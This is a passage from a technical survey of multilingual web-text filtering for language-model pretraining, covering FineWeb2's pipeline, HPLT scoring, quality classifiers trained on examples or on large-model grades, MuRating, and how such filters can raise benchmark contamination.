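The code documentation gives an older set of hand-chosen weights, which repeats documents with 100 to 999 copies eight times and those with 1,000 or more only once. Two "rehydrated" versions of FineWeb2 may therefore differ considerably.

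### What each stage added

Penedo and colleagues measured the effect of each stage by training 1.46-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens, one model per language after each stage. They publish detailed results for six of the nine languages. The table gives the average rescaled score.

| Language | Language identification | + deduplication | + rules | + rehydration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
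| Arabic | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| French | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
| Russian | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Turkish | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 |
| Average | 18.0 | 18.6 | 20.6 | 22.0 |

The rules added 2.0 points on average, rehydration 1.4 and deduplication 0.5. Some individual changes, such as the 0.9 points from the rules in Thai, are small enough to be noise. But the rules and rehydration each raised the score in all six languages, which would be unlikely if they had no effect. Deduplication lowered the score slightly in French and Thai.

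The rules raised HellaSwag accuracy in all six languages, by 1.9 to 4.5 percentage points. In Turkish, however, they lowered the scores on two tests where the model answers questions about a passage, from 25.6 to 20.6 and from 18.2 to 15.1. Rehydration more than made up for both losses.

These comparisons use equal training budgets, and in the smaller languages they involve a lot of repeated text. Thai FineWeb2 has 24.7 billion words, or roughly 47 billion tokens at the tokenizer's average of 1.92 per word. A run of 350 billion tokens would go through that text about seven times. The model trained on unfiltered text repeated its data less often but still scored lower.

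### Perplexity filtering

Before FineWeb2, several multilingual pipelines judged text with a small language model instead of relying only on separate counts. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) lists this technique, perplexity filtering, among the standard steps of early pipelines. For a text of *N* tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | preceding tokens)).

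Perplexity is lower when the model predicts the text better. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 200, the perplexity is 200.

The best-known version is Facebook's *CCNet* (2019), which trained a model on each language's Wikipedia to predict each token from the previous four. It used these models to measure the perplexity of crawled pages, then divided each language's pages by perplexity into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail. Each language needed its own boundaries because perplexities are not comparable across languages. *CulturaX* (2023), a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages, uses perplexity as one of several measures, alongside counts like those above.

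A model trained on Wikipedia assigns low perplexity to text that resembles Wikipedia, so the filter favours formal, factual prose over conversation, blog comments and forums with specialised vocabulary, even when these are carefully written. The CCNet developers noticed this and kept the high-perplexity tail in their dataset so that users could decide what to do with it. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity if the repeated phrases are common, so the filter does not replace rules on repetition. The filter also depends on a clean Wikipedia. A model trained on the Dagbani edition, which contains English articles, would have favoured English.

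Perplexity filtering was one of the methods that did worse than fastText in the DataComp-LM experiments on English text. The corpus comparisons below are weak evidence of how well it works in other languages, because CulturaX and FineWeb2 also differ in their sources and most other steps.

### How HPLT scores documents

HPLT, a European research project, also started with scores from a language model and later dropped them. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2.0 of the project's corpus, which uses simpler criteria that are easier to interpret. The main one is a score from 0 to 10 from a program called Web Docs Scorer. The project removed documents that scored below 5, had fewer than 500 characters, or had very short paragraphs on average.

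*Web Docs Scorer*, by the developer pablop16n, gives the formula as it stood before later refinements. The formula starts with a basic score of up to 10. Eight points depend on how much of the text is in the right language, and the other two on whether the document has long paragraphs. The program then rates five possible faults from 0 (severe) to 1 (absent): web addresses, digits, punctuation, unusual characters such as emojis, and repeated paragraphs. It multiplies the basic score by the lowest rating, by the second lowest, and by the average of the other three. One severe fault can therefore give an otherwise good document a very low score, which would not happen with a plain average.

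An Italian grammar page has a basic score of 9.3. It is rated 0.92 for having a few too many digits and 0.96 for some repeated headings, and it has no other faults, so its final score is 9.3 × 0.92 × 0.96 = 8.2. A Chinese page full of web addresses and lottery numbers has a basic score of 6.5 and a final score of about 1.5. Its two worst ratings are 0.44 and 0.56.

HPLT's developers chose limits for Spanish, then adapted them to other languages using the ratio of the languages' median punctuation rates. The median Spanish document has 2.4 punctuation marks per 100 letters, and a document gets the full rating if it has between 0.9 and 2.5. The Korean median is 7.3. Multiplying both limits by 7.3/2.4 gives a Korean range of 2.7 to 7.6, so the median Korean document gets the full rating. Under the Spanish limits, it would get 0.78 and lose about a fifth of its score. The developers use the inverse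 ratio for lengths, so a paragraph counts as very long at 1,000 letters in Spanish but at 369 in Japanese, where the median is 6.5 punctuation marks per 100 letters.

### FineWeb2, its predecessors and HPLT 3.0

Penedo and colleagues compared FineWeb2 with earlier multilingual corpora in 14 languages, and FineWeb2 produced the best model in 11 of them. The fairest part of the comparison covers five languages that they had not used to design the pipeline. For these, they trained each model on 100 billion tokens.

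| Language | FineWeb2 | HPLT 2.0 | CulturaX | Unfiltered Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.4 | 13.9 |
| Indonesian | 20.3 | 22.4 | 20.5 | 17.9 |
| Italian | 18.6 | 17.8 | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| Japanese | 21.8 | 13.6 | 18.0 | 16.1 |
| Vietnamese | 21.1 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 17.1 |

FineWeb2 scores 2.4 to 5.7 points higher than the unfiltered text. Its average lead over HPLT 2.0 comes entirely from Japanese, as both corpora average 19.25 over the other four languages. Burchell and colleagues acknowledge that their HPLT 2.0 pipeline has weak support for splitting Japanese and Korean text and that their data in those languages may be of lower quality. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the harm from handling one script badly than of any general advantage in how FineWeb2 sets its limits.

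Penedo and colleagues also tested 11 corpora made for particular languages, such as ArabicWeb24 and the Turkish VNGRS-Web-Corpus. Some of these beat FineWeb2, and they conclude that a pipeline designed by experts in a language can still do better than their automatic one.

*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger successor with 13 trillion tokens in languages other than English, compared with 4.9 trillion in FineWeb2. It has about twice as much French and Spanish but roughly the same amount of Norwegian. The data comes from the Internet Archive as well as Common Crawl. For most languages, the team now removes near-duplicates across all crawls, as FineWeb2 does. The team also sorts documents into levels from 5 to 10 by their Web Docs Scorer score, so users can choose their own cut-off.

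Oepen and colleagues trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each of four corpora, one model per language. After dropping tasks that gave no clear signal, they kept 26 tasks in Catalan, Czech, Finnish, French, Norwegian, Spanish and Ukrainian. HPLT 3.0 scored higher than FineWeb2 and HPLT 2.0, which scored about the same as each other, as they did in the four languages above. But all seven languages are European and put spaces between words, so the test does not cover the languages where FineWeb2's adjustments should matter most. FineWeb2 is also published without rehydration. If they used the files as published, they left out a step that added 1.4 points on average in the FineWeb2 experiments.

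In the test by Oepen and colleagues, MADLAD-400, which Google released in 2023, came first, ahead of both new corpora, despite having only a fifth as many non-English tokens as HPLT 3.0. It has about 10 billion tokens of Catalan, so the Catalan model trained on them about ten times. The researchers have no explanation for MADLAD-400's lead and call for further study. HPLT 3.0's size also counted for little in the test because every model trained on the same number of tokens.

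Oepen and colleagues also tested whether documents with higher scores make better training text. They took three samples of 100 billion tokens each from the Spanish part of HPLT 3.0: the highest-scoring text (about 15% of the total), the lowest-scoring text, and a random selection. The lowest-scoring text produced a clearly worse model, but the highest-scoring text was not clearly better than the random sample. French gave similar results. Oepen and colleagues suggest that the top documents may be too similar to one another. The scoring formula may also contribute, since a long, tidy page of advertising can score as highly as a long, tidy explanation. Rules like these are useful for removing the worst pages but much less useful for selecting the best, and a classifier trained on a large language model's grades outperforms FineWeb2's rules on the same raw text.

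## Classifiers trained on examples of good text

A classifier can learn to tell good text from ordinary text using examples of each, whereas rules can only count features. The English dataset DCLM-Baseline was filtered with such a classifier. Messmer and colleagues adapted the method to other languages, filtered FineWeb2 with it, and released the result in 20 languages as FineWeb2-HQ.

### Collecting the examples

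Messmer and colleagues wanted examples that were well structured and rich in knowledge, from sources that exist in many languages. They settled on five.

| Source | Contents | Size | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Collection | instructions and answers generated from templates | 514 million | 101 |
| Aya Dataset | instructions and answers written by people | 202,000 | 65 |
| MMLU | exam questions translated by professionals | 14,000 per language | English and 14 others |
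| OpenAssistant-2 | conversations with an assistant, some of them machine-written | 14,000 | 28 |
| Include-Base-44 | questions from local academic and professional exams | 23,000 | 44 |

They tested two sets of examples. The larger set includes the Aya Collection, which comes with no guarantee of quality, and the smaller set leaves it out. Each language gets up to 80,000 positive examples. For the larger set, the researchers used every example from the four smaller sources and filled the remaining places with a random sample from the Aya Collection. Turki and colleagues count about 20,000 German examples in those four sources, so the Aya Collection would supply about three quarters of the larger German set. The four sources hold only 137 Danish examples, too few to train a classifier on the smaller set.

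The negative examples are an equal number of random FineWeb2 documents in the same language. Some of these documents are bound to be good, so some labels are wrong, but Messmer and colleagues assume that most of the documents are neither well structured nor informative. They train a separate classifier for each language.

### Three ways to score a document

The fastText classifier learns a list of numbers for each word and each pair of neighbouring words (runs of up to four words in Chinese). To score a document, it averages these lists across the text and converts a weighted sum of the averages into a number between 0 and 1.

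The other two methods start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a document's content. Messmer and colleagues run the first 512 tokens of each document through XLM-RoBERTa, an existing model with 279 million parameters that covers 100 languages. The model produces 768 numbers for each token, and averaging them over the tokens gives the document's embedding, *e*. A small neural network then computes

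*h* = max(0, *W*₁*e* + *b*₁) and score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₂ · *h* + *b*₂))).

Here *h* holds 256 values, so the network has about 197,000 adjustable numbers. XLM-RoBERTa itself stays unchanged.

Cosine similarity needs no training and no negative examples. It compares the document's embedding with the embeddings *p*ᵢ of 8,192 randomly chosen positive examples and keeps the closest match:

score = maxᵢ (*e* · *p*ᵢ) / (|*e*| |*p*ᵢ|).

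Messmer and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 1,024 to 16,384 and saw no clear difference in the high-scoring documents. They did not test the 512-token limit, which is based on the assumption that a document that starts well continues well.

Most of the compute goes to the embeddings, which fastText does not need. Computing them for 20 languages took about 4,000 hours on H100 chips, a little less than four of the project's longer training runs took together. Training fastText or the small network takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor, and filtering all five test languages takes about 60 processor-hours. The embeddings are public, so other researchers can try a new classifier on the same documents with very little compute.

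The scores can rank documents, but they are not probabilities that a document is good, because good text is much rarer in the crawl than in the training examples. When Turki and colleagues followed this recipe for French, keeping the top 10% of the crawl meant accepting every document that scored above 0.045. If the scores are accurate for the balanced training set, a document at that cut-off is about 21 times more typical of random web text than of the positive examples.

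Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of a classifier. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on developing an Arabic model, tests three fastText classifiers against human labels. On one set of pages, two of them had high accuracy but identified none of the good pages. This can happen when good pages are rare. If 5 pages in 100 are good, a classifier that rejects every page is 95% accurate.

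### Results in five languages

Training language models on the filtered text is the more informative test. Messmer and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 70 billion and 119 billion tokens. They kept 10% of the documents in Chinese, French and German. The Arabic and Danish corpora were smaller, so they kept 56% and 65% of the documents to leave about 70 billion tokens in each.

The table gives average ranks. The language columns cover the 119-billion-token runs, with the number of benchmarks in brackets. The last column ranks the models from both budgets together, so its values are higher.

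| Scorer and example set | Chinese (15) | French (9) | German (8) | Arabic (16) | Danish (3) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, larger | 1.73 | 3.50 | 3.13 | 2.78 | 2.50 | 4.35 |
| Network, smaller | 2.43 | 3.56 | 4.50 | 3.25 | – | 6.11 |
| fastText, larger | 4.47 | 3.22 | 3.13 | 3.69 | 3.17 | 7.17 |
| fastText, smaller | 4.07 | 3.78 | 3.50 | 5.31 | – | 8.04 |
| Cosine, smaller | 4.07 | 4.00 | 3.75 | 5.03 | – | 8.10 |
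| Unfiltered | 5.23 | 5.28 | 5.25 | 3.97 | 3.33 | 8.72 |
| Cosine, larger | 6.00 | 4.67 | 4.75 | 3.97 | 1.00 | 8.79 |

If all seven datasets were equally good and the benchmarks independent, the difference between any two overall ranks would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 places. The best network ranks 4.4 places above the unfiltered text and the best fastText classifier ranks 1.6 places above it, so both probably help. Cosine similarity with the larger example set ranks 0.07 places below the unfiltered text, a difference far too small to show that it does harm.

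The ranking of the filters varies by language. In French, fastText came first, but its lead of 0.28 places over the network is small compared with a standard deviation of about one place for nine benchmarks. Cosine similarity came first in Danish, but on only three benchmarks. The network's advantage over unfiltered text is clearest in Chinese, at 3.5 places. In Arabic it is 1.2 places, and two of the other filters did worse than no filtering. Differences should be smaller in Arabic, because a filter that keeps more than half the documents leaves a corpus much like the original.

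FineWeb2-HQ uses the network trained on the larger example set and keeps 10% of the documents in each of its 20 languages. Its Arabic and Danish text is therefore filtered much more strictly than the text Messmer and colleagues tested in those languages.

### Why similarity to good examples is not enough

In a sample of 10,000 English documents, cosine similarity gave its highest score to an advertisement for renting rubbish skips, while the network gave its highest score to an encyclopedia-style entry on a county in Iran. A page's cosine-similarity score depends only on the closest matching example, so a single poor example can give a high score to every page that resembles it. This may explain why cosine similarity did worse with the larger set, which contains the unchecked Aya Collection.

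Ignoring the negative examples is probably a disadvantage too. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, analyse classifiers trained on equal numbers of good and ordinary documents. An ideal classifier of this kind gives document *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*₊(*x*) / (*p*₊(*x*) + *p*₋(*x*)),

where *p*₊ is how likely the document is among the good examples and *p*₋ how likely it is in the crawl. Suppose one document has values of 2 and 4, and another has values of 1 and 0.5. The first is more typical of the good examples, but its score is 0.33 and the other's is 0.67. The classifier therefore favours text that is unusual for the web as well as similar to the examples.

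To test whether this matters, they trained 350-million-parameter models on text selected either by such classifiers or by CRISP, a method designed to match the distribution of the good examples. With OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, as the good examples, the CRISP models were better at predicting OpenOrca text than the classifier models but did worse on the easier half of ARC. Strict filtering with a classifier raised the ARC score even when the resulting model was worse at predicting OpenOrca text than a model trained on unfiltered text.

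Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these filters work mainly by removing bad text. The French cut-off of 0.045 is consistent with this, since it keeps many documents that hardly resemble the examples. They did not test cosine similarity, so their analysis is a plausible but untested explanation of its poor results in FineWeb2.

### Which examples matter

Messmer and colleagues also trained the network on each source separately, then trained language models on 30 billion tokens of the text it selected. Using all the sources together gave the best average rank, 2.52. The Aya Collection alone (2.91), the Aya Dataset (3.17) and MMLU (3.57) also ranked better than no filter (4.09), while OpenAssistant-2 (4.53) and Include-Base-44 (5.42) ranked worse.

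They attribute the top result to the diversity of the combined set. The evidence for that is thin, because the combined set leads the Aya Collection by 0.39 places, and chance alone would give differences with a standard deviation of about 0.4. The two sets also overlap heavily, since in languages such as German the combined set draws most of its examples from the Aya Collection. The more useful result is that the Aya Collection works well by itself despite its uneven quality, because it covers about 100 languages and most of the curated sources cover far fewer.

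The failure of Include-Base-44 is too large to be noise. The likely cause is that its German part has only 139 questions, mostly from driving-licence exams, so a classifier trained on them can learn very little beyond the subject and style of a driving test.

Adding still more sources has had little effect. When Turki and colleagues added chats, synthetic instructions and material based on Wikipedia to the larger set, average accuracy rose by 0.5 points in Spanish, 0.4 in Chinese and 0.1 in French, and did not change in Arabic. Using every available French example instead of a sample lowered the average by 0.4 points. Drawing a new random sample of examples can produce differences as large as any of these.

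*MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a more direct way to choose examples for a classifier, which is to test first whether candidate text improves a language model in training. The hypothesis is that text which does will also make good examples for the classifier.

### Does the filter select for the test?

The MMLU questions among the positive examples are translations of the benchmark's own test questions, and Messmer and colleagues report gains on MMLU and other benchmarks. Their language models never train on the example sets, but a classifier trained on test questions might give high scores to web pages that contain copies of them.

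Even a classifier trained on instructions and forum posts can rank leaked benchmark questions highly. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 benchmark questions with their answers among 99,965 English web documents and scored everything with four quality classifiers. The DCLM-Baseline classifier, which was trained on such examples, put every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a mathematics test, in its top 5%. A filter that keeps all the leaked questions but only 10% of the documents makes leaked questions ten times as common in the training text.

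Godey and colleagues found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in the training text of OLMo-2, an open English model that used this classifier, compared with 1% for its predecessor. OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter version scored 6.2 points higher on the matching questions than on the rest. But EuroLLM-9B, a model with different training data, had a gap of 6.4 points, so the matching questions may be easier, or may have been in its training data too.

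To measure how benchmark text in the training data affected their results, Messmer and colleagues removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, then trained new models on 119 billion tokens. The table shows average ranks among the four models for each language, and MMLU accuracy in percent.

| Training text | English rank | English MMLU | French rank | French MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
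| Filtered | 1.50 | 34.0 | 2.06 | 28.95 |
| Filtered, matches removed | 2.11 | 32.2 | 2.06 | 28.75 |
| Unfiltered | 3.06 | 30.3 | 3.17 | 27.06 |
| Unfiltered, matches removed | 3.33 | 30.5 | 2.72 | 27.11 |

Models trained on the filtered text still score higher in both languages after the copied passages are removed, so those passages do not explain the whole benefit. They may explain part of it in English, where the lead on MMLU shrank from 3.7 points to 1.7. In French, the lead shrank from 1.9 points to 1.6.

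The English change is hard to interpret. All the English scores are whole tenths of a percent, which is consistent with tests of 1,000 questions, and at that size the standard error of a difference between two models would be about 2 points. The French ranks also suggest noise, because removing the matches improved the result for unfiltered text, and removing leaked answers should not help a model. A control run with the same number of random documents removed would have shown how much of each change was due to chance.

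After filtering, the share of matching documents stayed at 0.14% in French and rose from 0.16% to 0.19% in English, far less than the tenfold increase that is possible in theory. A match of 13 words is also often harmless. Messmer and colleagues give the example of a page that analyses the grammar of the preamble to the US Constitution, which an MMLU question also quotes. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) checked English corpora with several versions of this method and found matches for under 0.3% of the questions on nine of twelve benchmarks. The other three, including MMLU, had more matches, but these were in shared passages and did not reveal answers.

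Word-for-word matching also misses many leaks. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of a question among the material that can remain after exact copies are removed. Translations are a particular problem outside English. A French website may have its own translation of an MMLU question that shares no run of 13 words with the version in the French benchmark.

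*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two Nvidia models, describes a better check for leaked benchmark questions, which searches for related content and then judges each likely match. This check flagged only 0.09% of the samples in the data for the later stages of training, but these matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. Questions also leak into the web-scale stage of training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some public base models, given a few test questions, write out others from the same benchmark with their answers. Neither study examined FineWeb2-HQ.

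A filter can also favour a benchmark without any leaks, by selecting text on the same subjects and in the same style. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that such classifiers mostly do this. When they used questions from the easier half of ARC as the good examples, models trained on the selected text did better on that test than models trained on text selected with any other example set. They also proposed a general test of quality, in which a model trained on cleaner text should predict dirtier text at least as well as a model trained on the dirtier text. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling the words of some documents, but it did not hold consistently when a classifier's scores defined which text was clean.

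The multilingual results only partly support this argument. If resemblance to exams were the whole explanation, MMLU questions should be the best examples, but the Aya Collection had a better average rank. The scores from Turki and colleagues allow another check, because three of their benchmarks (two versions of MMLU, and Include) come from the same sources as the classifier's examples. In French, filtering raised these three by 2.3 points on average and the other five by 0.8. The gains were 1.5 and 0.9 points in Spanish, and 1.7 for both groups in Chinese. In Arabic, the three related benchmarks fell by 1.0 point while the others rose by 0.3. Selecting text that resembles the tests may therefore inflate the French result, but it can't explain the gains in Chinese.

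### Harder negative examples

Random web documents make easy negative examples. Many are menus, spam or broken text, and a classifier can learn to reject these without learning to recognise fluent text with little useful content. Turki and colleagues tried to correct this by scoring the corpus with a classifier trained in the usual way, then training a new classifier whose negative examples came only from the 50th to 75th percentile of those scores.

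One of these harder examples is a French page of school news from 2008 to 2012. It is well written and uses educational vocabulary, but it covers topics such as a newspaper collection and nursery school enrolment.

The table shows the average accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models trained on 103 billion tokens. A pooled classifier is trained on many languages at once.

| Classifier | Random negatives | Harder negatives | Change |
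|---|---|---|---|
| French only | 40.89 | 41.67 | +0.78 |
| Pooled, tested in French | 40.64 | 41.47 | +0.83 |
| Pooled, tested in Spanish | 38.55 | 38.87 | +0.32 |
| Pooled, tested in Chinese | 42.36 | 42.13 | −0.23 |
| Pooled, tested in Arabic | 37.58 | 36.99 | −0.59 |

None of these changes is clearly larger than the change that drawing a new sample of examples can cause. The French evidence is a little stronger without XWinograd, which causes most of the noise in the French results. On the other seven benchmarks, the French-only classifier averaged 38.2% with harder negatives, compared with 37.4% in each of its three runs with random negatives.

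Turki and colleagues report that combining pooling with harder negatives was the best strategy overall. Their overall figure matches the average of the French, Spanish and Chinese scores, without Arabic. Harder negatives raised the pooled classifier's average by 0.3 points on those three languages, but by less than 0.1 when Arabic is included.

The retention rate may explain the Arabic result. The Arabic filter keeps 56% of the documents, those above roughly the 44th percentile. The harder negatives come from between the 50th and 75th percentiles, so the new classifier learns to reject documents that the filter would otherwise have kept. It is also trained on no examples from the bottom half of the corpus, the half from which a lenient filter has to remove documents.

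## Classifiers trained on the grades of a large language model

A developer who has few good examples in a language, or doubts the ones available, can instead describe good text to a large language model and have it grade samples. Penedo and colleagues did this for FineWeb-Edu, then trained a small classifier to predict the grades.

Most multilingual projects reuse their 0-to-5 scale for educational value, or a close variant.

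| Grade | Typical page |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing of educational use |
| 1 | some basic information on an educational topic, perhaps among advertisements |
| 2 | a superficial overview that mixes educational and other material |
| 3 | introduces ideas from the school curriculum, but is incomplete or includes irrelevant material |
| 4 | clear and consistent, like a textbook chapter or a tutorial |
| 5 | outstanding, with detailed reasoning, and ready for use in a primary or grade school |

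### Testing the graders against people

*Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack et al., 2025) describes JQL, a filtering method that starts by checking whether large models can apply this scale in other languages. The team took 511 English pages that Llama-3-70B-Instruct had graded for FineWeb-Edu: 100 for each grade from 0 to 4, and the 11 they could find with a 5. Fifteen colleagues, most with a background in computer science, then graded the pages again, three to a page. In an earlier trial without a training session, some of them had misunderstood the written instructions.

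Even trained people agree only roughly on educational value. A majority agreed on the grade for 78.5% of the pages, but the highest and lowest grades were at least three points apart on about 14%.

Ali and colleagues machine-translated the pages into 35 mostly European languages and had 12 language models grade the translations, with the instructions in English. The smallest model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, did much worse than the others and often failed to return a valid grade. The researchers chose the best model from each of three developers: Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-3.1-24B and Llama-3.3-70B. All three did about equally well across the languages.

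The result is weaker evidence than 35 languages might suggest, because the test uses the same 511 pages in every language, all originally in English. It shows that a model can grade a translation about as well as the original, but not whether it would grade a Polish page on Polish history as a Polish teacher would. The sample also covers grades 0 to 4 evenly, whereas most web pages deserve a low grade. Telling a 0 from a 4 is easier than ranking two pages that both deserve a 1, so agreement with people is probably lower on ordinary web text.

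### Why the order matters more than the grade

Ali and colleagues chose the models by Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how far two graders put documents in the same order. When no grades are tied, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *dᵢ*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of documents and *dᵢ* is the difference between the two ranks of document *i*. Tied documents share the mean of their ranks, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

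Suppose people grade four documents 1, 2, 3 and 4. One model grades them 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gets every grade wrong but has a ρ of 1. Another grades them 1, 2, 4 and 3, so it gets two grades right but has a ρ of 0.8. A filter that keeps only the best document would keep the right one with the first model's grades, but not with the second's.

Gemma-3-27B behaves much like the first model. It tends to grade a point too high, so it was among the worst of the 12 at matching the exact grade, but the best at ranking. Ali and colleagues filtered Spanish text with two classifiers, one trained on Gemma's grades and the other on Llama's, which match the human grades more closely. The resulting language models did about equally well.

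These shifts make a fixed cut-off unreliable. For example, FineWeb-Edu's minimum grade of 3 would keep more text with Gemma as the grader than with Llama or Mistral. Ali and colleagues therefore set each classifier's cut-off at a percentile of its own scores, so a uniform shift doesn't change which texts are kept.

### Copying the grades

Each of the three models then graded about 14 million FineWeb2 pages, up to 500,000 per language, three times each. This took about 24,500 hours on H100 chips. The final classifiers trained on only 500,000 of these pages, spread evenly over the 35 languages, and training on more brought no clear gain. A smaller project could therefore grade far fewer pages, but it would still need a large pool to find enough of the rare pages graded 4 or 5, which Ali and colleagues oversampled.

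The classifiers resemble the small network that Messmer and colleagues used, but they predict a grade, have about 1,000 hidden values instead of 256, and use embeddings from a different encoder, Snowflake Arctic Embed 2.0. Training the encoder along with the network, instead of leaving it unchanged, made the predictions worse.

The three networks, one for each large model, share the embeddings, which account for nearly all the compute, so using three takes little more compute than using one. One A100 chip scores about 11,000 pages a minute, or 100 million in roughly 150 hours. Grading that many pages with the large models, at the rate above, would take about 175,000 hours on the faster H100.

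The JQL encoder processes up to 8,192 tokens of each page, compared with 512 in the method of Messmer and colleagues. Ali and colleagues found that the longer limit improved their classifiers by about 7 percentage points on average, and by up to 12 in languages such as Irish and Maltese. They did not train language models to test whether the longer limit affects the filtered text.

Across the 35 languages, the classifiers' scores correlated with the human grades at 0.72 to 0.74 on average. This is slightly higher than the correlation for the large models whose grades they were trained on, partly because a classifier can give a score of 2.7 where a large model can only give 2 or 3. Correlations were clearly lower for Irish, Maltese and Basque, probably because the encoder was trained on little text in those languages.

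### Gains over FineWeb2's rules

To test the filter, Ali and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters in 13 languages, including Spanish, German, Finnish and Turkish. They started from deduplicated FineWeb2 text and filtered it either with FineWeb2's rules or with the classifiers. To pass the classifier filter, a page had to score above a set percentile, the 60th or 70th, with all three classifiers. Each model trained on 27 billion tokens, or 14 billion in languages with less text.

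The outcome measure was the probability the model gave to the right answer, adjusted for the answer's length in tokens, on translated versions of MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC. At the end of training, it was 4.6% higher with a 60th-percentile cutoff than with FineWeb2's rules, and 7.2% higher with a 70th-percentile cutoff. Averaged over all of training, the gains were 4.3% and 6.7%. The 60th-percentile cutoff kept slightly more text than the rules did, so its gain did not come from stricter filtering.

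These are relative changes in a probability, so they can't be compared with the accuracy gains in earlier sections. If a model gave right answers an average probability of 0.30, a gain of 7.2% would raise it to about 0.32. That may change few of the model's answers and so have little effect on accuracy. Unless the measure also compares the options, a model can even score higher by assigning a higher probability to every option, including the wrong ones. Ali and colleagues chose this measure because it produces smoother learning curves than accuracy.

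The gain's consistency across languages is better evidence than its size. The classifiers clearly improved results in 11 of 13 languages, all but Lithuanian and Ukrainian. If the two kinds of filter were equally good, the classifiers would win in 11 or more languages only about 1% of the time. In Lithuanian, the pages that passed FineWeb2's rules already had much higher grades than in other languages, which may have left less to gain. The classifiers also beat the rules in Arabic, Thai and Chinese, which were not among the 35 languages.

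The evidence for using three classifiers instead of one comes from Spanish. Text that all three scored above the 70th percentile produced a better model than text chosen by the Gemma or Llama classifier alone. But requiring a high score from all three also keeps fewer pages, so some of the benefit may come from stricter filtering. A fairer test would have made each single classifier strict enough to keep the same amount of text.

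The classifiers can also agree on a wrong score. Their scores correlate with one another at more than 0.87, well above their correlation with the human grades. Disagreement among the human graders explains some of this gap, but the classifiers also use the same encoder and were trained on grades from models given the same instructions. If all three underrate a dialect or a style of writing, requiring them to agree will not correct the error.

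### MuRating: comparing pages in pairs

*MuRating* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares pages in pairs to decide which is better, instead of giving each a numerical grade. It also combines four existing ways of rating English text: GPT-4o with a question about educational value, an older Google model with a question about usefulness for training, the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and the DCLM-Baseline classifier. The last two were trained on English text, so the researchers needed a way to transfer their ratings to other languages.

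They collected ratings for 300,000 pairs of English pages. For pages A and B, *p* is the share of raters that prefer A. A model then learns a score *s* for each page such that

*p* ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*_A − *s*_B))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. If three of the four raters prefer A, *p* is 0.75 and A's score should be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the raters don't need to use the same scale.

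GPT-4o then translated pages into 17 languages, and each translated pair kept the preference given to the English pair. Some pairs contained pages in different languages. Others contained two translations of the same page, with *p* set to 0.5 so that the classifier would learn to score them equally. The ratings cost $9,740 and the translations $18,720.

Chen and colleagues used the resulting classifier to select the top 10% of the text in each language. They trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of this text and 200 billion tokens of English. The table compares this selection with others by average accuracy on 11 benchmarks in 18 languages.

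| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rated in English, then translated (MuRating) | 51.0 |
| Translated into English, then rated | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o compares pairs in the original languages | 49.2 |
| Random sample with 50% more tokens | 48.7 |
| FineWeb2 | 46.3 |
| HPLT 2.0 | 45.7 |

MuRating gained 2.3 points over a random sample that was 50% larger. Using GPT-4o to judge pages directly in each language gained only 0.5 points, but that method also used one rater instead of four, so the results do not separate the effect of the number of raters from the effect of using English. In a separate English experiment, the combined classifier scored 51.2, and the best single rater, the DCLM-Baseline classifier, scored 50.2. At 7 billion parameters, MuRating led the GPT-4o method by 1.1 points, but that comparison did not include a random sample.

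In the 13 languages that both methods cover, MuRating also beat the example-based FineWeb2-HQ by 51.8 to 49.0. This comparison is less well controlled, because MuRating selected from 16 crawls made between 2021 and 2024, while FineWeb2 covers many more. The difference could matter, since the random sample in the table also went through FineWeb2's pipeline and still beat FineWeb2 by 2.4 points. Either the extra tokens or the choice of crawls made about as much difference as the filter.

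Chen and colleagues prefer comparing pairs of pages because translation can shift a numerical grade without changing which page is better. They tested this on 200 pairs in Arabic and 200 in Spanish. GPT-4o's grades for a page varied noticeably between languages, especially in the middle of the scale, but its choice of the better page hardly changed. This supports using pairs to train one classifier for many languages. The advantage is smaller when choosing pages within a language, because a percentile cut-off already removes the effect of any shift that applies equally to all pages.

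The quality of the translation seems to matter little. Chen and colleagues repeated the process with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller translator, and compared how the two resulting classifiers ranked 10,000 pages per language. Kendall's tau was 0.90 in German and 0.86 in Arabic, so the classifiers ordered only about 5% and 7% of page pairs differently. But both classifiers learned from the same English preferences, so any bias in those preferences would appear in both rankings.

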